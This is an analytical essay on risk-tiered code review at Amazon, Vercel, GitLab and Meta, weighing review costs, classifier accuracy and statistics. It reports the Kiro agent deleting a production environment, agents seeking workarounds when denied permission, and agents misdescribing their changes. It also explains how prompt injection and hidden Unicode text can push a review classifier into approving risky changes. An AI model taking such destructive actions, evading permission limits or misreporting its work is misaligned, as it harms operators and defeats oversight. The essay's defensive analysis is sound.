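Business Insider reported that the policy covered "Tier-1" systems, meaning those whose failure directly affects customers. Engineers had to document each change through the company's formal process, get two people to review it, and use automated checks that enforce central reliability rules. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, quoted Treadwell as calling the approach "controlled friction" in the most critical parts of the retail business.

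The stakes justify a lot of review. If each lost order cost Amazon $5 (an invented figure), the 5 March outage cost $31.5 million. An extra $100 review would then pay for itself if it had a better than 1 in 315,000 chance of preventing such an outage.

But a stricter approval rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented that outage, because the change bypassed the approval process Amazon already had, and a two-reviewer rule can be bypassed the same way. The automated checks are therefore probably the most valuable part of the reset, if the deployment system blocks any change without a recorded approval. They could also limit how much of the retail site one change can reach at once, which would help even when both reviewers miss the fault.

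### Rating a service, a file or a diff

The table applies the three kinds of rule to invented changes. It assumes that checkout is a Tier-1 service and that none of the files involved is on a high-risk list.

| Change | Path rule | Size rule | Service tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a timeout in checkout from 30 seconds to 3 | Low | Low | High |
| Correct the spelling of a comment in checkout | Low | Low | High, unnecessarily |
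| Reset checkout's settings with a command typed directly into production | No file to match | No lines to count | High, if the policy covers direct changes |
| Change the date format in a minor service that checkout reads | Low | Low | Low, wrongly |

A tier set by service catches a small timeout change that a size rule would miss, and nobody has to guess which of checkout's files are dangerous. Authors can't lower the tier by splitting a change or describing it as routine. The tier can also apply to commands and settings that never appear in a pull request.

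Setting tiers by system rates many low-risk changes as high-risk. A big service contains help text, logging and tests as well as the code that charges cards, and a change to any of it needs two reviewers. A team could exempt a few types of file inside a Tier-1 service, but then it would need a path rule again, with the usual gaps.

False lows come mostly from dependencies. Suppose the minor service in the last row starts writing the day before the month in dates. Checkout misreads them and rejects every order, although no Tier-1 system has changed. Aviation's worst-failure rule would add every service that checkout can't work without to Tier 1, which might grow from 335 systems to thousands. It may be easier to make checkout tolerate bad data from minor services, so they can stay in a lower tier.

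In Amazon's own account of its AI-related incident, an AI tool drew a wrong conclusion from an outdated internal wiki page, and an engineer acted on the tool's advice. Few people would think to rate a wiki for risk, and tiers for services wouldn't cover it. Outdated pages have always misled people, but an experienced colleague might recognise an old procedure, while an AI tool can repeat it confidently to anyone who asks. The two reviewers could still have caught the resulting change if they knew the current procedure and didn't consult the same tool.

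### Kiro and the deleted environment

In an earlier incident, in December 2025, an AI tool acted directly on a production system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division. The tool was Kiro, a coding agent that AWS also sells to customers. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of the report.

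Amazon attributes the incident to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the fault affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that "one region" understates the effect, because Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate mainland China operation.

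The Financial Times also reported a second incident at AWS involving AI. Amazon called the claim entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. The role gave Kiro permission to delete the environment, and Kiro did so. Amazon points out that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any tool or with a person typing commands. The permission did determine how much damage was possible, but Amazon's argument is less convincing about how likely the damage was, since most engineers asked to fix a cost-reporting tool wouldn't start by deleting it. Orosz argues that the engineer is responsible for an agent's actions, as for a mistake made in a text editor, though this doesn't establish which safeguard would have worked. Orosz adds that agents can cause havoc in ways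 developers don't expect.

Tiers based on harm to customers would have correctly placed Cost Explorer fairly low, because a day without spending charts is a nuisance. The danger came more from the action than from the service, since deletion can be hard to reverse in any system. It therefore makes sense to require approval for deletion in every tier or to block agents from doing it.

Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access. It didn't specify in its statement whether a colleague checks each action or only the decision to grant access. Someone who approves access once can consider the worst that could be done with it, and might have noticed that Kiro's role was too broad, but they can't judge the hundreds of actions an agent may take afterwards.

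Limiting an agent's permissions isn't enough by itself. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and recreating it. An agent that learns it lacks permission may look for another way to do it. Brandwine reports dramatically better results from telling the agent that the action is forbidden because it would disrupt production. Amazon also uses fixed bans on destructive actions, a limit on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions generated for each task.

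### AI involvement or consequence

The Financial Times reported a sign-off rule that would have applied to AI-assisted changes by junior or mid-level staff. The rule for Tier-1 systems applied when a failure could hurt customers. In the earlier formula, p × d × L > c, AI involvement is evidence about p, the chance that the change is harmful, while the consequence of a failure is L, the loss.

There is a reasonable case for the AI trigger, because engineers may not understand changes they didn't write, and less experienced engineers are less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. Orosz suggests that such engineers may have trusted AI output too much before the March outages. Treadwell also acknowledged in the briefing note that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI.

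The probability of harm, p, usually varies much less than the possible loss, L. Suppose AI doubles the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, a reviewer catches half of the harmful changes, and a review costs $100. The review then pays for itself when the possible loss is above $20,000 without AI, or above $10,000 with it, so AI involvement changes the decision only for losses between those two figures. A fault in checkout could cost millions, which justifies a review whoever wrote the code, while a fault in an internal newsletter probably never does. Even if AI made harm ten times as likely, the threshold would fall only to $2,000.

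AI involvement is also hard to detect. Brandwine says that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs show when an agent acted for a particular person. Those logs would identify a change Kiro made, but not the March change, which an engineer made on an AI tool's advice. A rule based on agent identities would therefore have missed the only recent retail incident in which Amazon says AI played any part. Asking engineers to declare AI assistance would cover such cases, but they would have a reason not to declare it if doing so meant waiting for a senior colleague. As agents write more of the code, the AI trigger will also apply to nearly every change and no longer distinguish between them.

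The disputed facts matter most for deciding whether to add AI involvement to a rule based on consequence. If Amazon is right, an AI trigger would have covered one incident that week and missed the others. If the deleted line was right, AI-assisted changes had been contributing to outages for months, which would be a reason to watch them more closely. Even then, the number of incidents wouldn't show that AI made changes more dangerous. If engineers use AI for 80% of changes, about 80% of incidents will involve it even if it has no effect on risk. Amazon would have to compare incidents per thousand changes with and without AI, on similar systems. Neither its statements nor the press reports give those rates.

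Whoever is right, a tier for critical systems would have covered the 5 March change, provided that the change touched a listed system and went through the process. The tier would have applied whether a person, Q or Kiro wrote the change. AI involvement is more useful as a secondary signal, for instance for choosing a reviewer who knows the system better than the author does.

### The same few senior engineers

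Critics quickly objected that Amazon was asking for more human review while employing fewer people. Quinn makes this point about peer review after the Kiro incident. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* makes it about senior sign-off and cites the Financial Times figure of more than 30,000 layoffs since October 2025. That figure doesn't show how many qualified reviewers left, and Roytburg notes that the October cuts, of about 14,000 people, fell mostly on middle managers. Even without layoffs, a senior engineer who must approve the work of colleagues who use coding agents can be overloaded.

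Reviewers' workload depends heavily on whether review is triggered by the author's seniority or by the system affected. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight less experienced ones, and each person makes ten changes a week, all with AI. If a senior engineer must approve every change made by the other eight, the two senior engineers have 80 reviews a week, or 40 each. At half an hour per review, each spends 20 hours a week reviewing. If instead 30 of the team's 100 changes affect Tier-1 systems and each of those needs two reviewers of any rank, the team has 60 reviews. Shared among ten people, that is three hours each. The gap narrows if only the senior engineers understand the Tier-1 systems well enough to review changes to them, because they then have to do all 60 reviews.

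Waiting for review also matters more than it used to. Cochran, who worked on AI adoption in Amazon's developer-tools group until shortly before giving the spring 2026 talk *Lessons from Transforming Teams to AI Native Workflows*, explains that a one-day wait hardly mattered when the coding took five days, but is most of the total time when the coding takes an hour. Of the about 15 teams Cochran draws on, the most productive changed their review process and gave agents a production-like environment to test their work in. These teams had volunteered, so the finding may not apply to reluctant ones.

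Overloaded reviewers catch fewer problems. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Review targets could make this worse by giving engineers a reason to approve quickly. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) says that Amazon has in some cases measured its teams' work by counting code changes and reviews, and warns of the damage such measures can do when used as targets.

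The objection is therefore a good argument against sending every AI-assisted change to a senior engineer, but a weaker one against requiring two reviewers for systems where a mistake can cost millions. DORA's surveys found no evidence that heavyweight approval reduces failures, but they did support peer review. The Tier-1 rule needs a limit on the number of changes it covers. Teams can move harmless files out of critical services and use automated tests for checks that don't need judgement. On SE Radio (2026), AWS engineer Marc Brooker recommends writing explicit specifications from which tools can generate both code and tests, so that engineers rely less on reading every line. People still have to check the specification, but it is usually shorter than the code.

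### After the 90 days

If the reset began with the meeting on 10 March, it was due to end around 8 June. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced whether it extended the policy, made it permanent or let it lapse, and it has published no results.

Amazon's engineering leaders have since emphasized different aspects of human review. Brandwine argued in June that having a human approve each action isn't necessarily the gold standard, and preferred to make a named person accountable for an agent's work from start to finish. In July, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that AI coding tools make skill in reviewing code more important. These positions are compatible if people review fewer changes and review them better. In the October memo, Terkowitz told engineers that Amazon prefers to judge them by long-term outcomes rather than by how much AI they use. The memo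 concerns their role, not the approval of changes, but it is consistent with a policy based on consequences.

Even a good record over the 90 days would have been hard to interpret. Amazon introduced the policy after an exceptionally bad week, so the following months would probably have been better without it. If the retail site has severe incidents at random, once every 60 days on average, it has a 22% chance of having none in 90 days even if the policy has no effect. A fairer test would compare the 335 systems with those that narrowly missed the list. It would count smaller failures as well as severe ones, along with changes that engineers delayed or moved elsewhere to avoid the extra review.

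## Vercel: a language model that sorts changes by risk

Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses a language model to decide which changes need a human reviewer. The model can take into account what the new code does, which path rules, line counts and lists of critical services ignore. Vercel published the design and results in April 2026.

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository that holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. It receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and all of them used to need a human's approval. They took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Reviewers approved more than half without writing a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

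### What the model reads and returns

The model, one of Google's Gemini series, reads each pull request's diff, title and description and gives it one of two labels.

| High risk: a human must approve | Low risk: no human needed |
|---|---|
| Authentication | Interface and styling |
| Payments | Tests |
| Data integrity | Documentation |
| Security | Refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does |
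| Infrastructure | Features behind a switched-off flag |

Unlike a path rule, a model can distinguish a corrected comment in a login file from a change to the login check. But its only input is the pull request. In the earlier example of a payment timeout cut from 30 seconds to 3, the diff might contain only the two numbers and a few neighbouring lines. If none of those lines mentions payments, the model has little basis for rating the change as high risk.

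Two of the low-risk categories, test changes and refactors, are doubtful. A weakened test can let later faults through, and rating a refactor low-risk assumes that it doesn't change the program's behaviour, which is what a reviewer would check.

The model fills in a form with four fields in a fixed order: lines quoted from the diff, a rationale, a list of changes and the risk level. Most language models write one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. Because the risk level comes last, it can depend on the quoted evidence. If it came first, the model might only write a rationale to fit the level it had already chosen.

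The order may matter less than this suggests. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had three small models check 500 factual claims, with the justification either before or after the verdict. Putting the justification first raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for two of the models and lowered it by 1.5 points for the third. One of the two that improved doesn't write from start to finish, so the theory doesn't explain its gain. The quotations are still useful because an engineer can see at a glance what the model relied on, and a program can confirm that each quoted line is in the diff.

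Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always high-risk, and so is any change to a path protected by CODEOWNERS, a file that lists whose approval each part of the repository needs. Both rules can only add a human review.

As Phamous and colleagues describe Vercel's system, approval follows from the label alone. Mirage's AI reviewer has to look for faults before it approves a change, and Meta requires both a learned risk score and a model reviewer's confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Vercel mostly relies on CI and the author to find faults in a low-risk change.

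### Three phases and the conditions for stopping

Vercel introduced the classifier in stages:

1. **Silent classification.** The model labelled every pull request, but the label appeared only as an informational check and had no effect. Engineers compared the labels with their own judgement and spent about three weeks improving the model's instructions.
2. **Visible labels.** Vercel's agent posted the label and rationale on each pull request, with an "Incorrect?" link. When someone reported a genuine mistake, the team added that pull request to the classifier's test cases.
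3. **Enforcement.** The agent began approving low-risk changes, which satisfied the repository's approval rule. High-risk changes got a warning and still needed a human.

Before starting, Vercel set three conditions, any of which would end the experiment: a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the normal 1.7%; more than 7.2 rollbacks of deployed versions a week, also described as three times normal; or a negative turn in the team's mood. Setting these limits in advance was good practice, because a team that likes its new speed can easily excuse a bad week.

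The revert limit was loose, though. Teams rarely revert low-risk changes, so high-risk ones probably accounted for most of the 1.7%. If the limit applied to the whole repository and 58% of changes merged unread, the revert rate among the unread ones could have risen from under 0.5% to about 6% before the experiment had to stop. Phamous and colleagues also mention a 1% safety threshold for unreviewed changes, which is a much better test.

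Ona, which sells coding agents, also began with observation, spending two weeks noting which human reviews added nothing but an approval (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). The resulting policy lets an AI approve a change only if the change meets six criteria, including fewer than 1,000 changed lines and no edits to migrations, infrastructure or login logic. A person still merges it. Ona treats a switch to another AI model as a material change to the policy. Vercel's method needs the same precaution, because three weeks of tuning one model's instructions gives little evidence of how its successor will follow them.

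### Faster merges, and reviewers with less to read

Average merge time fell by 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9. The median was half an hour for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for those that people reviewed, so a minority of very long waits must have made up most of the average. Each active author merged 3.8 pull requests a week, up from 2.6. The busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m. Pacific time, when fewer colleagues may be around to notice a fault.

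According to the headline, 58% of pull requests now merge without a human reviewer. That can't be the share of all pull requests in the period the safety results cover, when 671 of 1,184 low-risk changes (57%) skipped review and every high-risk change needed a human. The 58% may come from a later period or cover only low-risk changes. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that AI approves 19.2% of pull requests there without a human.

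Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, which may be the most valuable result of the experiment. The improvement is plausible because each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five.

It is less clear that people reviewed high-risk changes better. They raised security concerns in 27.2% of reviews, up from 6.3%, but a warning that a change is high-risk prompts people to mention security whether or not they find a fault. Reviewers still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, compared with a rate of 12.4% before, even though they had less than half the work.

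One rollback during the experiment was tied to an incident. An engineer had changed how the site redirects visitors, in middleware that handles many requests. The classifier correctly rated the change high risk, but a human reviewer missed the problem and approved it. One case can't establish how often this happens, but a team that improves only its classifier won't prevent this kind of failure.

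### What zero reverts in 671 changes can prove

None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was later reverted, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed (0.39%). Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. That is true, but with only two reverts in total, the comparison could miss a real difference.

Vercel calculated the highest revert rate that is reasonably compatible with zero reverts using the Wilson interval, a standard method for small proportions. When nothing has gone wrong in n cases, its upper limit is

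z² ÷ (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 671 changes, that is 3.84 ÷ 674.84 = 0.57%, which Vercel rounds to 0.6%. If 232 changes a week merge unread (58% of 400), a rate of 0.57% would mean about 70 reverts a year. That might be quite acceptable for styling and documentation, and it is below Vercel's 1% threshold.

The comparison with reviewed changes is much weaker. If review had no effect, there would be a 19% chance that both reverts fell in the reviewed group. The same method gives a range of about 0.1% to 1.4% for that group's revert rate, so the rate for unread changes could be several times higher or much lower.

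A fair test would have to be far larger. Suppose that 0.8% of low-risk changes would need reverting without review, and that reviewers catch half of those, leaving 0.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.008 × 0.992) ÷ (0.008 − 0.004)² ≈ 5,800 changes.

Vercel had about a tenth of that. Even if every pull request in the repository were low-risk, collecting two such groups would take roughly half a year.

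The other problem, which more data of the same kind wouldn't fix, is that authors decided for themselves whether to ask for review, and people tend to ask when they are unsure. Suppose 0.8% of the changes they were unsure about had a serious fault and reviewers caught half of those faults, while 0.1% of the changes they were confident about had one. We would then expect two reverts among the 513 reviewed changes, and there would be an even chance of none among the 671 others. The figures could therefore look as they do even if review was working well.

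Vercel's results therefore support its policy for low-risk changes, which lets their authors choose whether to ask for review. The results don't support banning reviews of these changes, or assuming that the policy would work where authors submit agents' code without reading it and so don't know when to ask for review. Vercel could separate the effect of review from the authors' choices by sending a random half of low-risk changes to a reviewer.

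The revert count misses faults that nobody notices and small ones that a team fixes with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The reviewed changes aren't a bug-free baseline either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved commits.

Vercel reports that reviewers requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests and treats this as agreement with the classifier, but the figure may include pull requests that nobody reviewed. If it covers all 1,184, reviewers requested changes on about 11, all among the 513 they reviewed, which is a rate of about 2%. At the same rate, they would have requested changes on about 14 of the 671 they didn't review. Most of those requests would probably have been minor.

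### The security changes rated low

The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk, and the remaining 8% and 7% as low-risk. Some of the low-risk labels will be right, since a corrected comment in security code is harmless, but Vercel doesn't report how many were wrong.

Whether 8% is tolerable depends on how common such changes are and what they could cost. If 20 of the 400 weekly pull requests concern security, the model rates 1.6 of them low-risk. If authors skip review on these as often as on other low-risk changes, about 0.9 a week merges unread, minus any that the CODEOWNERS rule catches. That is about one in 250 unread merges, well below the earlier limit of one in 37 for losses of $200,000. But it is far above the limit of one in 4,000 for losses of $20 million, so with losses that large the tier would lose money despite the classifier's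 good score.

Vercel says it tuned the model to prefer false highs to false lows. It also tells the model to choose low when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. If the diff contains something suspicious, the model can satisfy both aims by choosing high when in doubt. The aims conflict when the danger lies in something the diff lacks. In the Mirage example, the faulty report download never checked which company a report belonged to. The model can't quote a line as evidence of a missing check, so it would rate the change low by default.

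The opposite default, rating a change high-risk unless the model can quote evidence of safety, would bring back much of the queue, as it would at Mirage. A reasonable compromise would be to let the model give a third answer, "unclear", whenever a change reads or writes customers' data and the diff doesn't show who is allowed to. Those changes would go to a human.

The "Incorrect?" link may also bias the classifier toward low ratings over time. Authors have a reason to click it when a high rating holds up a harmless change, but not when a risky change merges without review, and in that case they may not know the rating was wrong. If most of the reported errors are ratings that were too high, the test cases will gradually favor lower ratings. Having a person rate a random sample of low-risk changes each week, without seeing the model's label, would correct for this.

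A model can also give the same code change different ratings. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran models repeatedly on identical inputs with settings meant to make them consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed about 5% of the time overall, and about 40% of the time on the items where it changed at all. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed only 0.13% of the time on one of the same tests. The task was to pick the better of two answers, so the rates for rating code could be quite different, but borderline code changes are also the most likely to get inconsistent ratings.

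This matters if an author can get a new rating by pushing a trivial edit. Vercel pays about 5.4 cents per assessment and $51 a week, so it runs more than 900 assessments a week, or about two per pull request. Keeping the highest rating a pull request has received would remove the incentive to try again. For another $51 a week, Vercel could also have a different model rate every change and use the higher rating. The second model would miss some of the same changes, but it would be worth the money even if it prevented very little harm.

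### How text in a change can mislead the model

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. A comment in the code can therefore act as an instruction to the model, an attack called prompt injection. A comment can also mislead the model by describing the change falsely. A path rule is immune to both because it doesn't use comments as input.

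Some of this text may be invisible to people, because certain Unicode characters don't appear on the screen. GitHub keeps them in diffs and a model can read them, so Vercel strips them out before the classifier sees the change. Vercel also requires each new version of the classifier to resist three kinds of simulated injection. Passing these tests is a minimum, since Phamous and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time.

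Vercel therefore also limits what a misled model can do. The model can't run code, open files or call other services. It can only return one of two labels, which lead to an approval or a warning. If it returns anything else, or fails, the pull request goes to a human. (Vercel calls this "fail-open", though Google uses the term for the opposite.)

These limits stop an injected instruction from making the classifier leak a password or edit the repository, but they don't prevent a wrong approval, which is what an attacker would want from a classifier. A successful attack would get a high-risk change approved under a low-risk label, which is worse than the worst case Phamous and colleagues give, "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved". The damage is limited to what one pull request can do outside the protected paths, but that could be considerable in a repository with a sign-up flow.

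Limiting whose changes can be approved automatically is a stronger protection. Vercel's classifier rates changes from first-time contributors and placeholder accounts but never approves them. The open-source machine-learning library PyTorch (2026) planned an even narrower rule, limiting automatic approval to maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the affected files. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer can now approve PyTorch maintainers' pull requests.

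However, text from a trusted account may not be trustworthy, since attackers can steal accounts, as they did in November's GitHub campaign. A coding agent working for an honest engineer may also copy a planted instruction from a web page or bug report into its code. Even without an attacker, an agent may describe its work as a small refactor when it has changed what the program does. A team could guard against misleading descriptions by rating each change both with and without its title and description, and sending it to a human if the ratings differ.

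### GitLab's minimum levels for sensitive code

GitLab has designed a classifier that gives the model less power. *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* sets out four risk levels for merge requests: low, medium, high and critical. A scoring formula determines the level, and changes in certain sensitive domains can't be rated below a set minimum.

| Domain | How GitLab plans to detect it | Minimum level |
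|---|---|---|
| Login, sessions and permissions | Meaning of the change, file paths | High |
| Database migrations | Migration folders, `.sql` files, class names | High |
| Cryptography and secrets | Terms such as "cipher" and "vault" | Critical |
| Payments | Terms such as "billing" and "charge" | Critical |
| Audit records and personal data | Terms such as `audit_event`, handling of personal data | High |
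| Infrastructure and deployment | Files such as `Dockerfile` and `.gitlab-ci.yml` | High |

The final level is the higher of the two:

level = max(level from the score, minimum for the domain).

A three-line edit to session code might score low, but the minimum risk level for the login domain raises it to high. If a change falls into several domains, the strictest minimum applies. Unblocked, a developer tool, applies the same principle to policies that teams write in plain language. When several policies match a pull request, it uses the highest risk level among them.

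Vercel's CODEOWNERS rule also sets a minimum, but it depends only on paths. Some of GitLab's domains depend on what the code does, which should catch more false lows. If a domain check recognised 80% of the security changes that Vercel's model rates low, the 8% would fall to 1.6%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a missing permission check in an ordinary file can get past both the model and the domain check. Broad terms such as "charge" will also put some harmless changes in the critical level.

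In the first stage of the project, described in GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment*, the model answers a fixed question about each domain and gives its evidence, and ordinary code turns the answers into a score. The same answers always produce the same score, and a team can change a factor's weight without rewriting the model's instructions. Someone could still mislead the model into answering that a change has nothing to do with logins, but that answer couldn't lower a minimum based on a file path.

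Amazon's Prime Video split the work in a similar way. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), its engineers first wrote scripts to measure features of a change, such as its size and complexity, but separate scripts for each programming language were hard to maintain. They switched to a language model, whose values differed from the scripts' but followed the same trends. Such values are good enough for ranking changes by risk, but riskier to use with a fixed cut-off. If the cut-off were 10, for example, a value of 9 instead of 11 could put a change in a lower tier.

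GitLab also plans to use information that isn't in the diff, including past incidents, failed CI runs, and how many other services depend on the changed code. This could help with the payment timeout, which looks harmless to someone who doesn't know what relies on it. Whether an AI tool wrote the change is only one of many inputs.

The assessment runs once, when the author opens the merge request or marks it ready. If an agent adds a database migration afterwards, the level stays the same, and a note shows how many commits have arrived since. That is acceptable for now because the level neither blocks nor approves anything. A team that uses such a level to decide who reviews a change needs to repeat the assessment after every commit, as Mirage does.

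GitLab has no results to compare with Vercel's. In late September 2026, the first stage was unfinished. GitLab was storing the model's answers, but no running code turned them into a score, and no merge request showed a risk level.

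## Meta: risk scores and automatic landing

Meta assesses a change's risk partly from what happened after earlier changes were merged, whereas Vercel's classifier only reads the change itself. Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a serious fault such as a broken core feature or a problem with privacy, security or billing. Its RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system uses the score to help decide which changes can land (Meta's word for merging) without human review.

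*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that in a year, the amount of code in each change landed by a person rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of agents. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). As the volume grew, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

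Users saw much less of this growth. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises internal Meta figures from a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or better features rose by 36%. Major incidents rose by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing them rose by 70%. If these figures all covered the same code, incidents per change would have fallen by more than half (1.4 ÷ 3.2 = 0.44). Meta judges RADAR by its incident rate per change, which can fall even when the total number of incidents rises.

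### From code freezes to a risk score

The score began as a way to relax code freezes. Meta stops most changes from landing at times such as Black Friday, when usage is high and few engineers are around to fix a fault. At first, a freeze blocked every change, including harmless ones to internal tools. Later, managers picked an expert in each area to list the riskiest paths, and Meta froze only those.

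*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested the experts' lists on past changes. The lists would have stopped 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, only modestly better than the 27% or so that stopping the same number of changes at random would have caught. A fairly simple statistical model caught 60.8% of incidents without stopping more changes.

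This is a rare direct test of a path rule against a learned score, and the path rule did badly. But Meta had asked the experts for the most important code, and the test counted every incident equally, so preventing the worst ones would have earned no extra credit.

The model's best predictor was whether the change included a file from an earlier change that caused an incident. The size of the change and whether the code belonged to a core service also mattered. Earlier research on commits had found size useful too.

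In the winter freeze of 2023, the score stopped only 16% of changes, and authors landed about a third of those anyway after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes landed and incidents fell by 52%. These results are encouraging, but other changes at the company during the year may have contributed. Meta (2025) adds that more than 10,000 changes landed during a sensitive period in 2024 "with minimal production impact", but gives no incident count. By then the company had 19 uses for its risk tools.

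### Training on past incidents

Most researchers who try to predict faulty changes have to guess which change caused a fault, usually by working backwards from the fix. Meta has better data because its engineers investigate each serious incident and record what triggered it. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained their models on about 855,000 changes from one part of the company, of which 1,981 had caused incidents.

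The researchers' best model was a version of CodeLlama, Meta's language model for code, that had already been trained on Meta's past changes. Each training example contained a change's title, test plan and edited lines, followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't. To score a new change, the researchers left out the digit and took the probability that the model assigned to "1" coming next.

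Only about one change in 430 had caused an incident, so a model could have been right 99.8% of the time by always predicting 0. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the training data to have five harmless changes for every harmful one. As a result, the raw score isn't a realistic probability, but it can still rank changes from safest to riskiest.

Meta therefore sets its thresholds as percentiles. P5 lets through the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores, and P50 the lowest-scoring half. A percentile fixes the share of changes that pass but doesn't limit their risk. If agents made every change twice as risky, half would still pass at P50 once Meta had recalculated the percentiles, and those changes would cause twice as many incidents.

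The researchers tested the models on 181,052 later changes, which had caused 305 incidents.

| Share of changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the simple statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model is much better than the simple model at picking out the most dangerous changes, but for finding the safest half, its advantage is only about 12 of the 305 incidents. Training it also took two to four hours on 64 high-end processors, while the simple model trains in minutes on ordinary ones. A company that wants a low-risk tier could reasonably start with the simple model if it has recorded which changes caused its incidents.

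Prime Video built its risk model for a similar purpose, to relax freezes during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* reports that 92.6% of the changes the model flagged were risky, and that it found 78.8% of the risky changes. The 92.6% figure probably depends on a test set with an unusually high share of risky changes. If only one change in 1,000 were risky, the model would have to flag fewer than one in 15,000 safe changes to match that figure. Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event.

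### Flagging 10% to catch 60%

The RADAR paper gives a stronger operating point, at which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 100,000 changes at Meta would cause an incident, the score would flag 10,000 changes and catch 60 of those 100.

| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
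| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044%, or 1 in 2,250 |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But 9,940 of the 10,000 flagged changes cause no incident, and 40% of the incidents come from unflagged changes.

Under the earlier rule, p × d × L > c, a $100 review that catches half the harm is worth its cost on flagged changes when an incident costs more than about $33,000. On the rest, it is worth its cost only when an incident costs more than $450,000. A company whose incidents typically cost $100,000 should therefore review only the flagged changes.

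The score estimates the chance of an incident but gives almost no information about how bad it would be, because every incident counted the same in training. Harm that nobody noticed is also missing from the training data. The statistical model rates changes that only create new files as safer, which is usually right because little else uses the new code yet. But it would also give a safer rating to an agent's new page that lets customers download one another's reports.

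People normally reviewed those past changes before they landed, so the models learned which changes cause incidents despite review. Suppose one type of change is harmful 1 time in 1,000 and reviewers never catch the harm, while another is harmful 1 time in 100 and reviewers catch 90% of it. Both cause one incident per 1,000 changes, so both should get the same score. If Meta stops reviewing them, the first type will still cause one incident per 1,000 changes, but the second will cause ten. Retraining on changes that landed without review would gradually correct this, but only after some of the incidents had happened.

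### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR, as Meta described it in May 2026, uses the score as one check among several:

1. It identifies who or what wrote the change. Besides people, the authors include codemods, which are programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, and RACER, an AI agent. RACER works from runbooks, each a stored prompt for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code.
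2. It excludes open-source code, code that affects Meta's financial reporting, and code that needs extra reviews. For people's changes, it also checks the author's role, the CI results, and lists of forbidden phrases and file names.
3. It compares the risk score with the threshold for that type of author.
4. An AI reviewer reads the change. It must put every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security problem or a large structural change sends the whole change to a person.
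5. An automated change that passes waits for a set delay, during which a person can still reject it. Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes to 2,000.

| Author | Default threshold | Human review if the change passes |
|---|---|---|
| A person | P5 | After landing, or none if it meets stricter criteria |
| An AI tool | P20 | None, unless someone steps in during the delay |
| A RACER runbook on the approved list | P50 | None, unless someone steps in during the delay |

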